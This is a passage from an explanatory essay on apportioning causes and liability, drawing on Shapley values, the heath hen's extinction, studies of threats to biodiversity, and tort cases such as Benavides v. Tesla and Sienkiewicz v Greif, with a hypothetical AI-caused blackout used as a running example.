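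However, Sharma uses a different calculation to separate the agent's share from the infrastructure's, and it assumes an order. It first measures the effect of repairing the infrastructure while the agent keeps its policy, and then compares that policy with the best available one. For the network, this order would assign 90 to the infrastructure and 10 to the AI, while the opposite order would assign 20 to the infrastructure and 80 to the AI. Sharma describes the split as exact, but the splits from both orders add up to the total. Sharma's order assigns the entire interaction to the infrastructure, which would suit an AI developer trying to avoid liability.

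### Shares chosen for their incentives

People can also choose shares of liability based on the behaviour those shares encourage. In *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation*, Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues (2026) study a supply chain in which a shock forces one firm to cancel a contract. The firm that loses the contract must then cancel one of its own, and so on until the cancellations reach a final customer. If each firm pays only for the loss it directly causes, the first firm may choose a cancellation that costs its immediate partner slightly less but sets off a long and expensive chain.

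Under one proposal, each firm pays a fixed percentage of the total loss, whichever chain of cancellations occurs. Firms will then choose the cheapest chain, because every firm gains by keeping the total low. The recommended percentages reflect how many of the possible chains each firm belongs to, and equal the Shapley value of a game based on counting those chains. But these shares do not measure who contributed to a particular loss, and a firm can owe money for a chain that never reached it. Charging that firm would be wrong as a finding about who caused the loss, but it may be acceptable as a contract, since the firms agree to the percentages before the shock and pay less on average than if each covered only its direct losses.

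## How do biologists assign causes to extinctions?

Biologists who study an extinction usually want to know how to prevent the next one. They have to decide which causes to list and which to tackle first, though they rarely have to assign each cause a percentage of the loss. These decisions are difficult because the causes often arrive one after another over many decades, and the earlier ones change how much harm the later ones do.

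### The end of the heath hen

The heath hen was a ground-nesting grouse of the eastern United States. It was a subspecies of the greater prairie-chicken, which still lives in the Midwest. Johnson and Dunn (2006), in *Low genetic variation in the Heath Hen prior to extinction*, put its numbers in the tens of thousands at the start of the nineteenth century. By 1870, hunters had wiped it out on the mainland, according to Kamm (2015), in *The Life and Death of the Heath Hen*. Laws to protect it dated from the 1790s, but the penalties were small, and Massachusetts let towns vote to suspend its closed seasons.

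By 1890, heath hens survived only on the island of Martha's Vineyard, Massachusetts. Most of the later counts come from the ornithologist Alfred Gross, who reported them in the letter *The Heath Hen* (1923) and the paper *Banding the Last Heath Hen* (1931).

| Year | Heath hens on the island | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 120–200 | Fire in 1894 |
| 1907 | Fewer than 80 | Reserve opens by 1908 |
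| Spring 1916 | 800 counted, perhaps 2,000 in all | Fire in May, then an influx of goshawks |
| 1917 | Fewer than 150 | |
| 1920 | About 600 | |
| 1921 | 314 | |
| 1922 | 117 | |
| 1923 | Fewer than 50 | Blackhead disease confirmed in one bird |
| 1927 | 13, including two females | |
| December 1928 | 1 | Last seen in March 1932 |

The 1916 fire killed many female heath hens because it came in the nesting season, when they tended to sit tight on their eggs. It also burned the cover that hid the survivors from goshawks. The fire and the hawks interacted, because the hawks would probably have caught fewer birds in unburned scrub. Project Upland's *The Unfortunate Story of the Heath Hen* adds that early conservationists had prevented fires to protect the habitat, which let dry grass and wood build up. This buildup made the 1916 fire worse.

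The cause of the population's collapse after 1920 is less clear. In 1923 Gross blamed a surplus of males, which he traced mainly to the deaths of nesting females in the fire. In related birds, surplus males harass the females and damage eggs and young, so he proposed penning up many of the males during the breeding season. But the population had roughly quadrupled between 1917 and 1920, which is hard to explain if too few females could breed. Gross acknowledged that the effect had been delayed but didn't explain why.

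By 1931 he was blaming inbreeding for the birds' failure to raise young. He cited several males with degenerated sexual glands. Kamm describes a similar condition in captive males and suggests that a poor diet or confinement in cages could have caused it.

Johnson and Dunn later tested DNA from 21 museum specimens collected in the 1890s. Two heath hens picked at random had a 0.36 chance of carrying different versions of one stretch of DNA, compared with 0.84 to 0.97 for recent prairie-chickens from Kansas, Nebraska, Minnesota and Missouri. Heath hens had little genetic variation, then, well before their final decline. Yet they multiplied at least tenfold between 1908 and 1916, so low variation alone did not prevent a recovery. It may still have made them less fertile or less resistant to disease later on.

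Disease is another possible cause. Blackhead is an often fatal infection that spreads among poultry, and Kamm notes that the reserve's manager let geese feed in the same fields as the heath hens. Kamm's first confirmed case is from 1923, when the population had already fallen from about 600 to fewer than 50. Arvidson, in *The Decline and Fall of Tympanuchus cupido cupido*, dates an epidemic to 1920 and traces it to domestic turkeys. Disease could explain most of the collapse if Arvidson's date is right, but only the end of it if the infection arrived in 1923.

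### Which change would have saved it?

The result of the but-for test depends on when we imagine removing a cause. If hunting had stopped early enough to leave several populations on the mainland, a fire on one island could not have threatened the whole subspecies. Kamm considers the loss of the mainland range the most important cause. But hunting produced that loss, so ranking the loss above hunting treats two stages of the same process as separate causes.

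In *Can We Learn From the History of the Heath Hen?*, Wilcove (2014) suggests that conservationists should have acted earlier and established backup populations elsewhere. A backup population would probably have saved the heath hen, but nobody at the time knew how to establish one. Gross records that people released heath hens on Long Island and the Massachusetts mainland while the birds were abundant on Martha's Vineyard, and that every release failed. Attempts to breed them in captivity also failed.

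Without the 1916 fire, the birds would probably have survived beyond 1932. They might still have died out later, since dry fuel would have kept building up and all the birds would have remained on one island. The fire is therefore a likely but-for cause of extinction *by 1932*, but perhaps not of extinction at any date. Wright and Puppe object to adding the time of a harm just to rescue the but-for test. But the date matters in its own right for conservation, because another twenty years would have given people time to learn how to move the birds.

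By 1927 only two females were left, and removing any one threat would probably have achieved little. Protection from hawks would not have cured infertility, and healthy birds could still have died in a fire or a cold, wet spring. Each of these late threats might therefore fail the but-for test, while mainland hunting, which had ended more than fifty years earlier, would pass it.

### Extinction debt

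Hunting on the mainland left the heath hen with an extinction debt, which Brook, Sodhi and Bradshaw (2008) define in *Synergies among extinction drivers under global change* as extinction that occurs long after the disturbance that caused it. They distinguish the processes that shrink a large population from those that eliminate a small one. Hunting or forest clearing may cause the original decline, and then inbreeding, a shortage of mates or a run of bad weather can wipe out the remaining population.

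Suppose a species lives in three separate places, each with an independent 2% chance every year of a fire that kills all the animals there. If survivors from the other places can repopulate a burned one before the next year, the species dies out only when all three burn in the same year. The chance of that is 0.02³, or 8 in a million per year, and less than 0.1% over a century. If hunters eliminate two of the populations, the chance that the third burns within a century is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Fire kills the last animals in both cases, but hunting made extinction likely.

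Ecologists estimate a "minimum viable population", usually the number of animals needed for a 99% chance of surviving for 100 years. Brook and colleagues report that the median estimate across species is a few thousand. Even at its peak in 1916, the island population was probably no larger than 2,000. This suggests that the recovery was less secure than it looked, though it doesn't prove that the population was doomed, because the number required varies widely with local conditions.

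Examining the last survivors of a species may not reveal what caused its decline. Simberloff (1994), in *The ecology of extinction*, calls habitat loss the greatest ultimate cause of current extinctions, but warns that the last few individuals may look healthy or seem to die by chance. When Gross trapped the last heath hen in April 1931, he found it plump and strong, with no sign of disease or external parasites.

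Some extinctions happen long after their causes begin. Brook and colleagues describe an experiment with 281 laboratory populations of water fleas, some of which lasted much longer than theory predicted. Plants can persist for even longer, because trees live for many years and seeds survive in the soil. Peh and Bird (2026), in *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction*, argue that this is probably why so few plant extinctions have been recorded from invasive species, which are species that people have introduced and that harm native ones. A count of completed extinctions will therefore miss much of the damage from slow causes.

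### How counting rules change the answer

Peh and Bird examined 981 animal and plant species that the Red List, a global database of extinction risk, classed as extinct or extinct in the wild in October 2023. They sorted the species by how the records described the role of invasive species. Adding their categories one at a time gives very different answers to the question of how many extinctions invasive species caused:

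| Extinctions counted | Share of all 981 |
|---|---|
| Invasive species were the only cause | 9% |
| Also those where they were one of several causes | 22% |
| Also those where they were likely one of several causes | 32% |
| Also those where they were possibly one of several causes | 34% |

The second category contains 13% of the extinctions, the third 10% and the fourth 3%. Together with the 9% in the first category, they make up 34% of extinctions, although the rounded figures add up to 35%. People could accurately cite 9% to play down invasive species or 34% to campaign against them, as long as they explained what they had counted.

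Counting only the extinctions that invasive species caused alone leaves out any damage that also needed a second cause. Counting every extinction in which they played a part attributes all of that damage to them, so the totals for different causes can add up to more than 100%, as they did for the blackout. Peh and Bird cite an early study in which habitat loss affected 85% of threatened species and invasive species affected 49%, a total of 134%.

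The counting rule also changes which animals seem most vulnerable. Molluscs make up 51% of the species driven extinct by invasive species alone, but birds are the largest group among those whose extinction had several causes. This is partly because the rosy wolfsnail, a predator that people brought to Pacific islands to control another introduced snail, wiped out 51 species of native snail in less than ten years. Many extinct birds had suffered from both hunting and introduced predators.

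Researchers who agree on a rule may still disagree about what happened to each species. Clavero and García-Berthou re-examined extinction data that Gurevitch and Padilla had used, and the share linked to invasive species rose from 2% to 25%. Records are also often sparse, and Peh and Bird cite an estimate that biologists know the cause of only about a quarter of current extinctions.

Some chains of events do not fit into a single category. Sodhi et al. (2009) note that clearing a forest can kill animals directly, but can also let in hunters, invasive species or disease. In Hawaii, according to *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions*, feral pigs changed the habitat in ways that helped spread invasive mosquitoes, which carried malaria to native birds. Investigators could count those losses under invasive species, habitat change or disease. If they counted them under all three, removing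 the pigs might appear to solve three separate problems.

### Do threats usually make each other worse?

Brook and colleagues argued in 2008 that threats commonly reinforce one another, so most estimates of extinction risk were too low and conservation aimed at one threat would often fail. They cited an experiment by Mora and colleagues on microscopic aquatic animals called rotifers. The researchers fragmented the rotifers' habitat, removed some of the animals to imitate harvesting, and warmed the water. Populations exposed to the combined threats declined up to 50 times faster than those exposed to a single threat.

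If that comparison is with the most harmful single threat, the effect must be synergistic, because adding three effects could make the decline at most three times as fast. A comparison with a very mild threat would be weaker evidence of synergy. The figure is also a maximum, not a typical value, and laboratory rotifers may respond differently from forest birds.

Several threats can also be dangerous together without amplifying one another, so a large combined risk is not evidence of synergy. Kimmel, Clark and Tilman calculate in *Impact of multiple small and persistent threats on extinction risk* that a threat with a 1% chance of causing extinction each decade has a 9.6% chance of doing so over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

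*Halting predicted vertebrate declines requires tackling multiple drivers of biodiversity loss* (Capdevila, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,129 series of population counts for 1,281 vertebrate species, each covering at least ten years between 1950 and 2019. The original sources recorded up to three threats per population: exploitation (such as hunting and fishing), habitat loss, pollution, climate change, invasive species or disease.

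Their method had three main steps:

1. They modelled how the logarithm of each population's size changed over time, with separate effects for each threat and each combination of threats. The model also allowed for similarities between related species, nearby sites and successive years.
2. For each combination, they predicted the trend twice, once with the interaction included and once with only the separate effects added together.
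3. They compared the predictions. If the 80% credible interval for the difference included zero, they called the combination additive. Otherwise, it was synergistic if the actual decline was steeper than the sum and antagonistic if it was gentler.

In the global model, between 78% and 89% of the combinations involving each threat were additive. The rest were antagonistic, and none were synergistic. Amphibians were the main exception. When Capdevila and colleagues modelled them separately, most of the non-additive combinations were synergies, especially those involving disease, exploitation and invasive species. However, the amphibian data contained only 83 series.

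These results are good evidence against assuming that threats to vertebrates usually amplify each other. They are weaker evidence that the effects are additive, because "additive" here includes every case in which the data could not show a difference from additivity. For populations facing both pollution and invasive species, the estimated trend was a fall of about 10% a year, with an interval from a 67% fall to a 134% rise. A strong synergy could easily go undetected with an interval that wide. Capdevila and colleagues also note that changing the 80% threshold changes the classifications. Their model works with logarithms, so its additive baseline is what ecologists who work with numbers of animals would call multiplicative.

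### Why experiments and population trends may disagree

According to Capdevila and colleagues, reviews of experiments generally find that synergy is the most common non-additive effect. The results may differ partly because experimenters control the strength of each threat, while the population records show only whether a threat was present. A river with a trace of pesticide and a heavily contaminated river both count as polluted. If synergies occur mainly when threats are severe, a model that mixes mild and severe cases could miss them.

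Averaging across places with different conditions could also hide synergies, much as averaging hid the interaction in Pearce and Greenland's group of two people. Capdevila and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why synergies seem so scarce globally.

The results might also depend on which populations were included. Each needed at least ten years of records, so a population that several threats wiped out quickly could be missing. Longer records would not necessarily solve the problem. When Capdevila and colleagues required at least 20 years of data, the estimated effects of threats moved closer to zero, perhaps because threats come and go over such long periods.

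The two groups also mean somewhat different things by synergy. Capdevila and colleagues measured interactions among six external threats. Brook and colleagues included processes inside a shrinking population, such as inbreeding and the difficulty of finding a mate. They cite a study by Fagan and Holmes of ten vertebrate species monitored until they died out, whose declines sped up near the end. Such acceleration could follow from a single external threat, so the results from Capdevila and colleagues do not rule it out.

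Even when threats have additive effects on a population's growth, it can be impossible to divide the blame for an extinction between them. Suppose a population would grow by 5% a year without threats, and each of two threats reduces this growth by 4 percentage points. With either threat alone, the population grows by 1% a year. With both, it shrinks by 3% a year, and 1,000 animals become about 48 within a century. The effects on growth are additive, but the population nearly dies out only when both threats are present. Whether we can divide the blame depends on the outcome we choose to explain, as it did with the forces that were additive for acceleration but not for energy.

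### Removing threats one at a time

Capdevila and colleagues also used their model to estimate what would happen if each threat disappeared. For the 1,740 threatened populations, they removed the effects of one threat and its interactions, then recalculated the trends. In the table, an improvement of 100% would be enough to halt the typical decline.

| Threat | Populations affected | Yearly trend when it acts alone (interval) | Improvement if removed |
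|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 30.6% | −0.9% (−15.5 to 15.4) | 82% |
| Habitat loss | 27.2% | −0.4% (−17.0 to 18.7) | 17% |
| Pollution | 7.2% | −1.8% (−17.5 to 17.1) | 7% |
| Climate change | 6.1% | −3.1% (−17.2 to 17.1) | Substantial |
| Invasive species | 5.7% | −6.0% (−30.8 to 10.1) | 14% |
| Disease | 3.0% | −4.6% (−14.9 to 6.5) | 10% |
| All six | – | – | 226% |

Populations threatened by invasive species had the steepest average decline, but removing exploitation would help more because it affects over five times as many populations. Removing any one threat was not enough to stop the typical decline. Removing three together could stop it, but only if they were exploitation, habitat loss and either climate change or invasive species.

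The intervals are so wide that the ranking of the separate trends is uncertain. All of them include zero, so even the direction of each threat's average effect is in doubt. Capdevila and colleagues also did no causal analysis, so if people hunt mostly where animals are declining for some other reason, the model could predict a benefit that a hunting ban would not have. The researchers describe the removals as effects on predicted trends and say they do not intend them as a ranking for conservation.

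### Extinctions that policy could avoid

*Threat reduction must be coupled with targeted recovery programmes* (Stewart, Venditti and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar but-for measure to future bird extinctions. It defines a threat's "maximum avoidable contribution" as the difference between the losses expected if threats continue and the losses expected if that threat stops completely.

Stewart and colleagues first built a model that predicts a bird species' Red List category from its threats, location and evolutionary relatives. They then gave each category a chance of extinction within 100 years, including 99.9% for Critically Endangered, 66.7% for Endangered, 10% for Vulnerable and 1% for Near Threatened. If ending habitat loss moved a species from Endangered to Vulnerable, that would prevent an expected 0.667 − 0.1 = 0.567 extinctions. They simulated the fate of 9,873 bird species 1,000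 times to allow for uncertainty and chance.

If threats continue, biologists expect about 517 species to die out in the next century. Ending habitat loss and degradation would prevent about 141 of those extinctions, more than ending any other threat. Ending every current and future threat would prevent about 263 and leave 254. We could therefore say that habitat loss accounts for 27% of the expected extinctions or 54% of the avoidable ones.

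Stewart and colleagues suggest that some of the 254 remaining species are suffering from past damage or have populations too small to withstand bad luck. Only 60 to 70 Cebu flowerpeckers survive in the Philippines, for example, and the model predicts that the species will still be at risk even after every threat is gone. The best remedy for such a species may have little to do with the cause of its decline. The flowerpecker may need habitat restoration or captive breeding.

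Like other but-for savings, the avoidable contributions of different threats need not add up to the benefit of ending them all. Suppose hunting and habitat loss make a bird Critically Endangered, ending either would leave it Endangered, and ending both would make it Near Threatened. Each threat then has an avoidable contribution of 0.999 − 0.667 = 0.332. These add up to 0.664, but ending both threats would avoid 0.989. A government that assessed the two policies separately would underestimate the value of doing both. This could affect many species, since 94% of the threatened and Near Threatened birds with listed threats had more than one.

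How important each threat looks also depends on which outcome is measured. Stewart and colleagues measured the variety of bird body shapes, which reflects the different ways birds feed and move. Ending hunting and collection would protect almost half as much of this variety as ending habitat loss, but would require action for only 591 species rather than 1,658. The estimates are uncertain, but a government that cares about variety might reasonably give hunting more attention than it would if it counted only extinctions.

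These figures are forecasts based on statistical associations. In the model, birds threatened by wood plantations have a slightly lower extinction risk, but this doesn't mean that plantations protect them. The model also assumes that every threat could end immediately, so the measure is most useful for estimating a policy's maximum benefit, and a real policy would probably achieve less.

### What can we know about a single extinction?

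The figure of 27% for habitat loss is a total across many species. Like a country's outage statistics, it does not apply to any single case. Biologists need evidence about a particular species to learn why it disappeared.

One approach is to test whether a suspected cause was enough by itself. The great auk, a flightless seabird, disappeared after intensive hunting between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries. *Demographic reconstruction from ancient DNA supports rapid extinction of the great auk* simulated populations under a range of conditions and calculated how much hunting would have wiped them out in every case. That amount was well below realistic estimates of how many birds people killed. Genetic data from 41 birds showed no sign that the species was in danger before hunting intensified, though the sample was small and the data came from only one genetic marker.

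That is strong evidence that hunting alone could have caused the great auk's extinction, though it doesn't rule out other contributing causes. If hunting was enough by itself, removing another threat while the hunting continued would not have saved the species.

Biologists can also look for evidence of when a cause arrived. Black rats reached Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, in 1899, and two native rat species apparently died out within a decade. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* describes how Wyatt and colleagues tested museum specimens of the native rats for a parasite common in black rats. They found its DNA in specimens collected after the black rats arrived but not in earlier ones. People on the island at the time also reported many sick native rats.

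The timing makes disease a likely cause, but biologists can't test whether the parasite would have killed the rat, because the rat is extinct. For most past extinctions, they have no specimens from both before and after a disease arrived, so its role remains speculative. For the heath hen, tests on specimens from 1920 to 1922 could help show whether blackhead arrived in time to cause the collapse, if enough suitable specimens survive.

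## How do courts divide liability for harm that cannot be split?

A court has to decide who pays even when the evidence is poor and the causes made each other worse, whereas biologists can leave the cause of an extinction open until better evidence turns up. The court's decision depends first on whether the harm can be split.

### Divisible and indivisible harm

In the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Lord Phillips uses diseases to illustrate the difference between divisible and indivisible harm. Asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, gets worse the more asbestos dust a person inhales. If a worker inhaled dust at two factories, each employer made him sicker by some amount and pays for that amount. The harm is divisible, even if judges can only estimate the amounts roughly. Malaria comes from a single mosquito bite, so more mosquitoes make the disease more likely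 but no more severe. Similarly, heavy smokers are more likely to develop lung cancer, but its severity once it starts doesn't depend on how much they smoked. Both diseases are indivisible harms, meaning that there is no factual basis for saying which part each wrongdoer caused.

The imaginary blackout caused both divisible and indivisible harm. If engineers can identify the streets that the AI fault alone would have blacked out (a loss of 10) and those that the ageing alone would have blacked out (a loss of 20), a court can treat those losses separately. The other 70 is indivisible because it needed both causes.

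Without good records, nobody may be able to identify those streets, so it matters who has to prove that a loss is divisible. According to Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog critical of the change, American courts moved this burden during the twentieth century from victims, who had to show each defendant's share, to defendants, who had to show their own shares or risk paying for everything. Under the later rule, a company that kept no logs of its AI's decisions can't benefit from the missing logs.

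### One award of 100

Suppose a customer suffers an indivisible loss of 100, and a court assigns 40% of the responsibility to the AI company and 60% to the utility. Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the whole 100 from either company, which may then seek a contribution from the other. Under several liability, the AI company owes the customer only 40 and the utility only 60.

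The customer may also be partly at fault, perhaps for letting a backup generator run out of fuel. Under the old common law, any such fault barred the victim from recovering damages. Goudkamp and Klar (2016), in *Apportionment of Damages for Contributory Negligence*, explain that most jurisdictions replaced this rule in the first half of the twentieth century, mainly because road accidents were increasing. Under comparative fault, the court reduces the victim's damages by the victim's percentage of the fault. Some American states still refuse any payment if that percentage exceeds a limit, often 50%.

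If the customer is 20% at fault and the companies split the remaining 80% in the same ratio as before, these are the amounts that each party finally bears:

| Rule | Both companies can pay | The utility is insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | AI company 40, utility 60 | AI company 100 |
| Several | AI company 40, utility 60 | AI company 40, customer 60 |
| Joint and several, customer 20% at fault | AI company 32, utility 48, customer 20 | AI company 80, customer 20 |
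| Several, customer 20% at fault | AI company 32, utility 48, customer 20 | AI company 32, customer 68 |

When both companies can pay, joint and several liability and several liability lead to the same final amounts, though joint and several liability saves the customer from having to pursue both companies. When the utility is insolvent, the choice between the two rules determines who bears its share. A court could also divide the missing 48 between the AI company and the careless customer in proportion to their fault, leaving them with about 62 and 38 respectively.

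A party whose fragility contributed to a disaster may well be insolvent. A utility that couldn't afford new transformers before a blackout is unlikely to have money for damages afterwards. Several liability would leave much of the loss with the customers, while joint and several liability would make the AI company pay for the utility's neglect as well as its own fault.

### What the percentages measure

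A finding that the AI company was 40% responsible doesn't mean that it caused 40% of the loss. The UK Supreme Court's *Jackson v Murray and another* (2015) concerned a 13-year-old girl who got off a school minibus in Scotland on a winter evening. A car travelling at about 50 mph hit her when she ran out from behind the minibus. The driver had seen it but had not slowed down. He would have missed her at a reasonable speed, and she would have been safe if she had waited, so his conduct and hers were both but-for causes of the whole injury.

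The trial judge assigned 90% of the responsibility to the girl. An appeal court reduced this to 70%, and the UK Supreme Court reduced it to 50% by three votes to two. Nobody disputed the facts at the final appeal. Lord Reed accepted that no apportionment could be "demonstrably correct". The driver had breached a duty to someone else, while the girl had neglected her own safety, and he thought these two kinds of fault had no common measure.

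British courts consider both how blameworthy each party was and the "causative potency" of what each did. Lord Denning illustrated the distinction in a 1949 case about a man killed while riding on the steps of a dustcart. Standing there was equally dangerous for a careless employee and a boy at play, but the employee might be more to blame. Goudkamp and Klar object that judges have never properly explained causative potency and seem to ignore it in practice. *Jackson* supports their complaint, because the first appeal court counted a car's power to injure people as causative potency, while an earlier court had counted it as part of the driver's blameworthiness.

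Australian courts also say that they use both factors. Canadian courts use only blame. In the United States, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of the law, lists a person's awareness of the risk, any intention to cause harm and the strength of the causal connection as factors, but gives no formula for combining them. So a jury could assign 40% of the responsibility to an AI company because its software made a small difference, or because it made a large difference but the company had been only slightly careless. Researchers therefore shouldn't use percentages from verdicts to estimate how much damage AI causes.

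### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67% responsible. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the jury set total compensation at $129 million. Tesla owed $42.6 million of this and did not have to cover the remaining $86 million or so, which follows the pattern of several liability. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million in total.

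The 33% figure also affects a dispute over punitive damages. Before the trial, the parties agreed to limit these to three times the compensatory damages. Tesla says this means three times its own share, which would reduce its total bill to $172 million. The plaintiffs say it means three times the full $129 million, or $387 million, which would allow the $200 million punitive award to stand.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed. In July, Florida's attorney general asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or reduce the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was pending that summer, according to the U.S.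 Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, argues that the verdict would create a duty to install non-standard safety features. The dispute is about which better car the court should compare Tesla's with, much like the dispute over comparing a faulty AI with a better one that nobody had supplied.

The Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, argues in its press release *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This argument is weak by itself, because a company could act outrageously and still receive the smaller percentage of blame if somebody else behaved even worse or contributed more. The group's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, is more relevant.

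### When nobody can prove the cause

Courts assign percentages of responsibility only after deciding that a defendant is liable. The victim normally has to show that the harm probably would not have happened but for the defendant's wrong. In *Hotson* (1987), a boy injured his hip falling from a tree, and a hospital failed to diagnose the injury for five days. There was a 25% chance that prompt treatment would have prevented his disability. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the boy had not proved causation, so he could not claim even a quarter of the damages for his disability.

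One substitute for but-for proof, often used by American courts, is to ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. This allows a jury to find that both of the merging fires caused the house to burn down. But the phrase leaves unclear how large a factor has to be, and jurors may use it to say who they think should pay. Wright and Puppe, who prefer the NESS test, blame the American Law Institute for 75 years of confusion between causation and responsibility. The Institute's latest summary separates "factual causation" from "scope of liability".

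British courts look for a "material contribution" when harm builds up from several exposures. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a worker developed a lung disease after inhaling silica dust, only some of which came from his employer's breach of duty. He didn't have to prove that he would have stayed healthy without the breach. The employer had to pay for the whole disease, partly because it never argued that the disease was divisible. In later cases of this kind, courts limited each defendant's payment to its share of the harm.

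A "material increase in risk" is a weaker requirement, because the defendant may not have contributed to the harm at all. In *McGhee* (1973), an employer provided no showers at a brick kiln, and a worker who cycled home covered in dust developed dermatitis. Doctors agreed that washing would have reduced his risk, but couldn't say whether it would have prevented the disease. The House of Lords held the employer liable anyway. It refused to do the same in *Wilsher* (1988), where a premature baby went blind. The hospital had given him too much oxygen, but he also had four other conditions that could have blinded him.

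Judges later explained the difference by saying that brick dust was the only possible agent in *McGhee*, while *Wilsher* involved several. Lord Phillips notes that they did not explain the principle behind this limit. If courts applied this limit to a blackout, the relaxed rule might not help the victims, because an AI fault and a worn relay do damage in different ways.

### From Fairchild to Sienkiewicz

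The British courts developed the relaxed rule mainly in cases about mesothelioma, a fatal cancer almost always caused by asbestos. It typically begins at least 30 years after exposure. The medical experts in *Fairchild* (2002) could not say whether one fibre, a few fibres or many had started the disease. Each victim had worked for several careless employers, so each employer could argue that the fatal fibres had probably come from another. The House of Lords rejected this defence. Lord Bingham accepted that an employer might have to pay for a disease it had not caused, but thought leaving the victims with nothing would be a greater injustice.

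*Barker v Corus* (2006) decided how much each employer should pay. Suppose the damages are 100, and a bankrupt employer was responsible for 70% of the exposure and a surviving employer for 30%. Under *Barker*, the surviving employer pays only 30. Lord Hoffmann reached this result by treating the damage as the *risk* of the disease, which can be divided in proportion to exposure even though the disease itself cannot.

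Lord Phillips later pointed out that if judges can measure each employer's share of the risk, they could use the same figures to decide who probably caused the disease. If one of two employers was responsible for 70% of the exposure, it would then be liable for everything and the other for nothing. *Barker* let judges avoid that result, but it also left many victims with only part of their compensation, because some of their employers had since gone out of business.

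Parliament reversed this part of *Barker* later the same year. Under section 3 of the *Compensation Act 2006*, any employer liable for mesothelioma owes damages for the whole disease, so the surviving employer pays 100. It can then seek contributions from the others, which courts normally base on how long each employer exposed the victim. Section 3 covers only mesothelioma. At Work Partnership's *Legal News* explains that in *Heneghan* (2016), the Court of Appeal extended the *Fairchild* principle to lung cancer caused by asbestos, but each employer had to pay only its own portion. Of two people with the same work history, one could therefore receive 100 for mesothelioma and the other 30 for lung cancer.

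*Sienkiewicz v Greif* concerned a much smaller exposure. Enid Costello worked at a factory in Cheshire between 1966 and 1984 and died of mesothelioma in 2006. The trial judge found that asbestos in the general environment gave her a risk of 24 in a million, and that light exposure at the factory raised this to 28.39 in a million, an increase of about 18%. He rejected the claim because the factory had not doubled her risk.

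The doubling test uses the same calculation as for Joe's insecticide. For Costello, it gives a chance of 4.39/28.39, or about 15%, that she would have avoided the disease without the factory's asbestos. This chance exceeds 50% only when an exposure more than doubles the risk.

The UK Supreme Court unanimously held the employer liable for the full damages, of which it would have owed roughly 15% under *Barker*. The court required only a material increase in risk, and left trial judges to decide when an exposure was too small to count. The justices doubted that population statistics alone could show what caused one person's disease. Lord Phillips called the consequences for employers "draconian", but thought Parliament had chosen them.

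Luo and colleagues describe the court as assigning full responsibility to the workplace exposure. That accurately describes who had to pay, but the court did not rule out that asbestos in the general environment had also contributed.

Even full liability does not help a victim who has no employer or insurer left to sue. The *Mesothelioma Act 2014* set up a scheme to pay some of these victims. A government could create a similar fund for people harmed by technology whose makers have gone bankrupt.

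### Victims who were already vulnerable

Under the thin-skull rule, a wrongdoer cannot avoid liability for an injury by arguing that it occurred only because the victim's body was weak. If a careless blow that would only bruise most people fractures the skull of someone with unusually thin bones, the wrongdoer is liable for the fracture. In the English case *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), molten metal burned a worker's lip and triggered cancer in tissue that was already prone to it. The employer was liable for his death, even though most people would have suffered only a burn. An AI company might make the equivalent argument about damage that occurred only because a network was weak.

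Wright and Puppe describe a "no worse off" limit to this rule, under which a wrongdoer is not responsible for an injury that other, innocent conditions would almost certainly have produced anyway. They distinguish this limit from the but-for test because it concerns responsibility rather than causation. If a man's bad back would have forced him to retire in two years, a driver who injures it today would owe him for two years of lost work rather than twenty.

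If we treat the ageing network like a thin skull, the AI company owes 80, which includes the whole interaction. The ageing would have caused the remaining 20 anyway. We get the same result by counting the ageing first and the AI fault second. The thin-skull rule therefore amounts to using one order of counting, and its purpose is to protect vulnerable people rather than to measure what each cause contributed. Under the Shapley value, which splits the interaction equally, the company would owe only 45.

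In the blackout, though, the utility owns the weak network, while its customers suffer most of the losses. A customer who sues the AI company doesn't need the thin-skull rule, because the utility is another possible wrongdoer. The rule would matter more if the utility sued for damage to its own transformers, or if a hospital with obsolete computers sued after an AI fault shut them down.

It is unclear how far the rule protects such organisations. People don't choose to have thin skulls, but an organisation usually decides how much to spend on maintenance, and a court could treat neglect as comparative fault. Many of an organisation's losses are also purely financial, which negligence law often doesn't compensate.

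English courts have changed their view on whether a wrongdoer must pay for losses made worse by the victim's lack of money. In *The Liesbosch* (1933), the owners of a sunken dredger could not afford to replace it and hired another at greater expense. The House of Lords refused to make the wrongdoer pay the extra cost. In *Lagden v O'Connor* (2003), it abandoned that approach and allowed a driver with little money to recover the higher cost of hiring a car on credit. After *Lagden*, a financially fragile company could more plausibly recover too. But the driver was an individual, and lacking money is different from choosing not to maintain equipment.

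### Software under the EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software and AI systems. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they were not careless. Under Article 12, victims can hold two or more businesses jointly and severally liable for the same damage. A business that pays may seek money from the others under national law.

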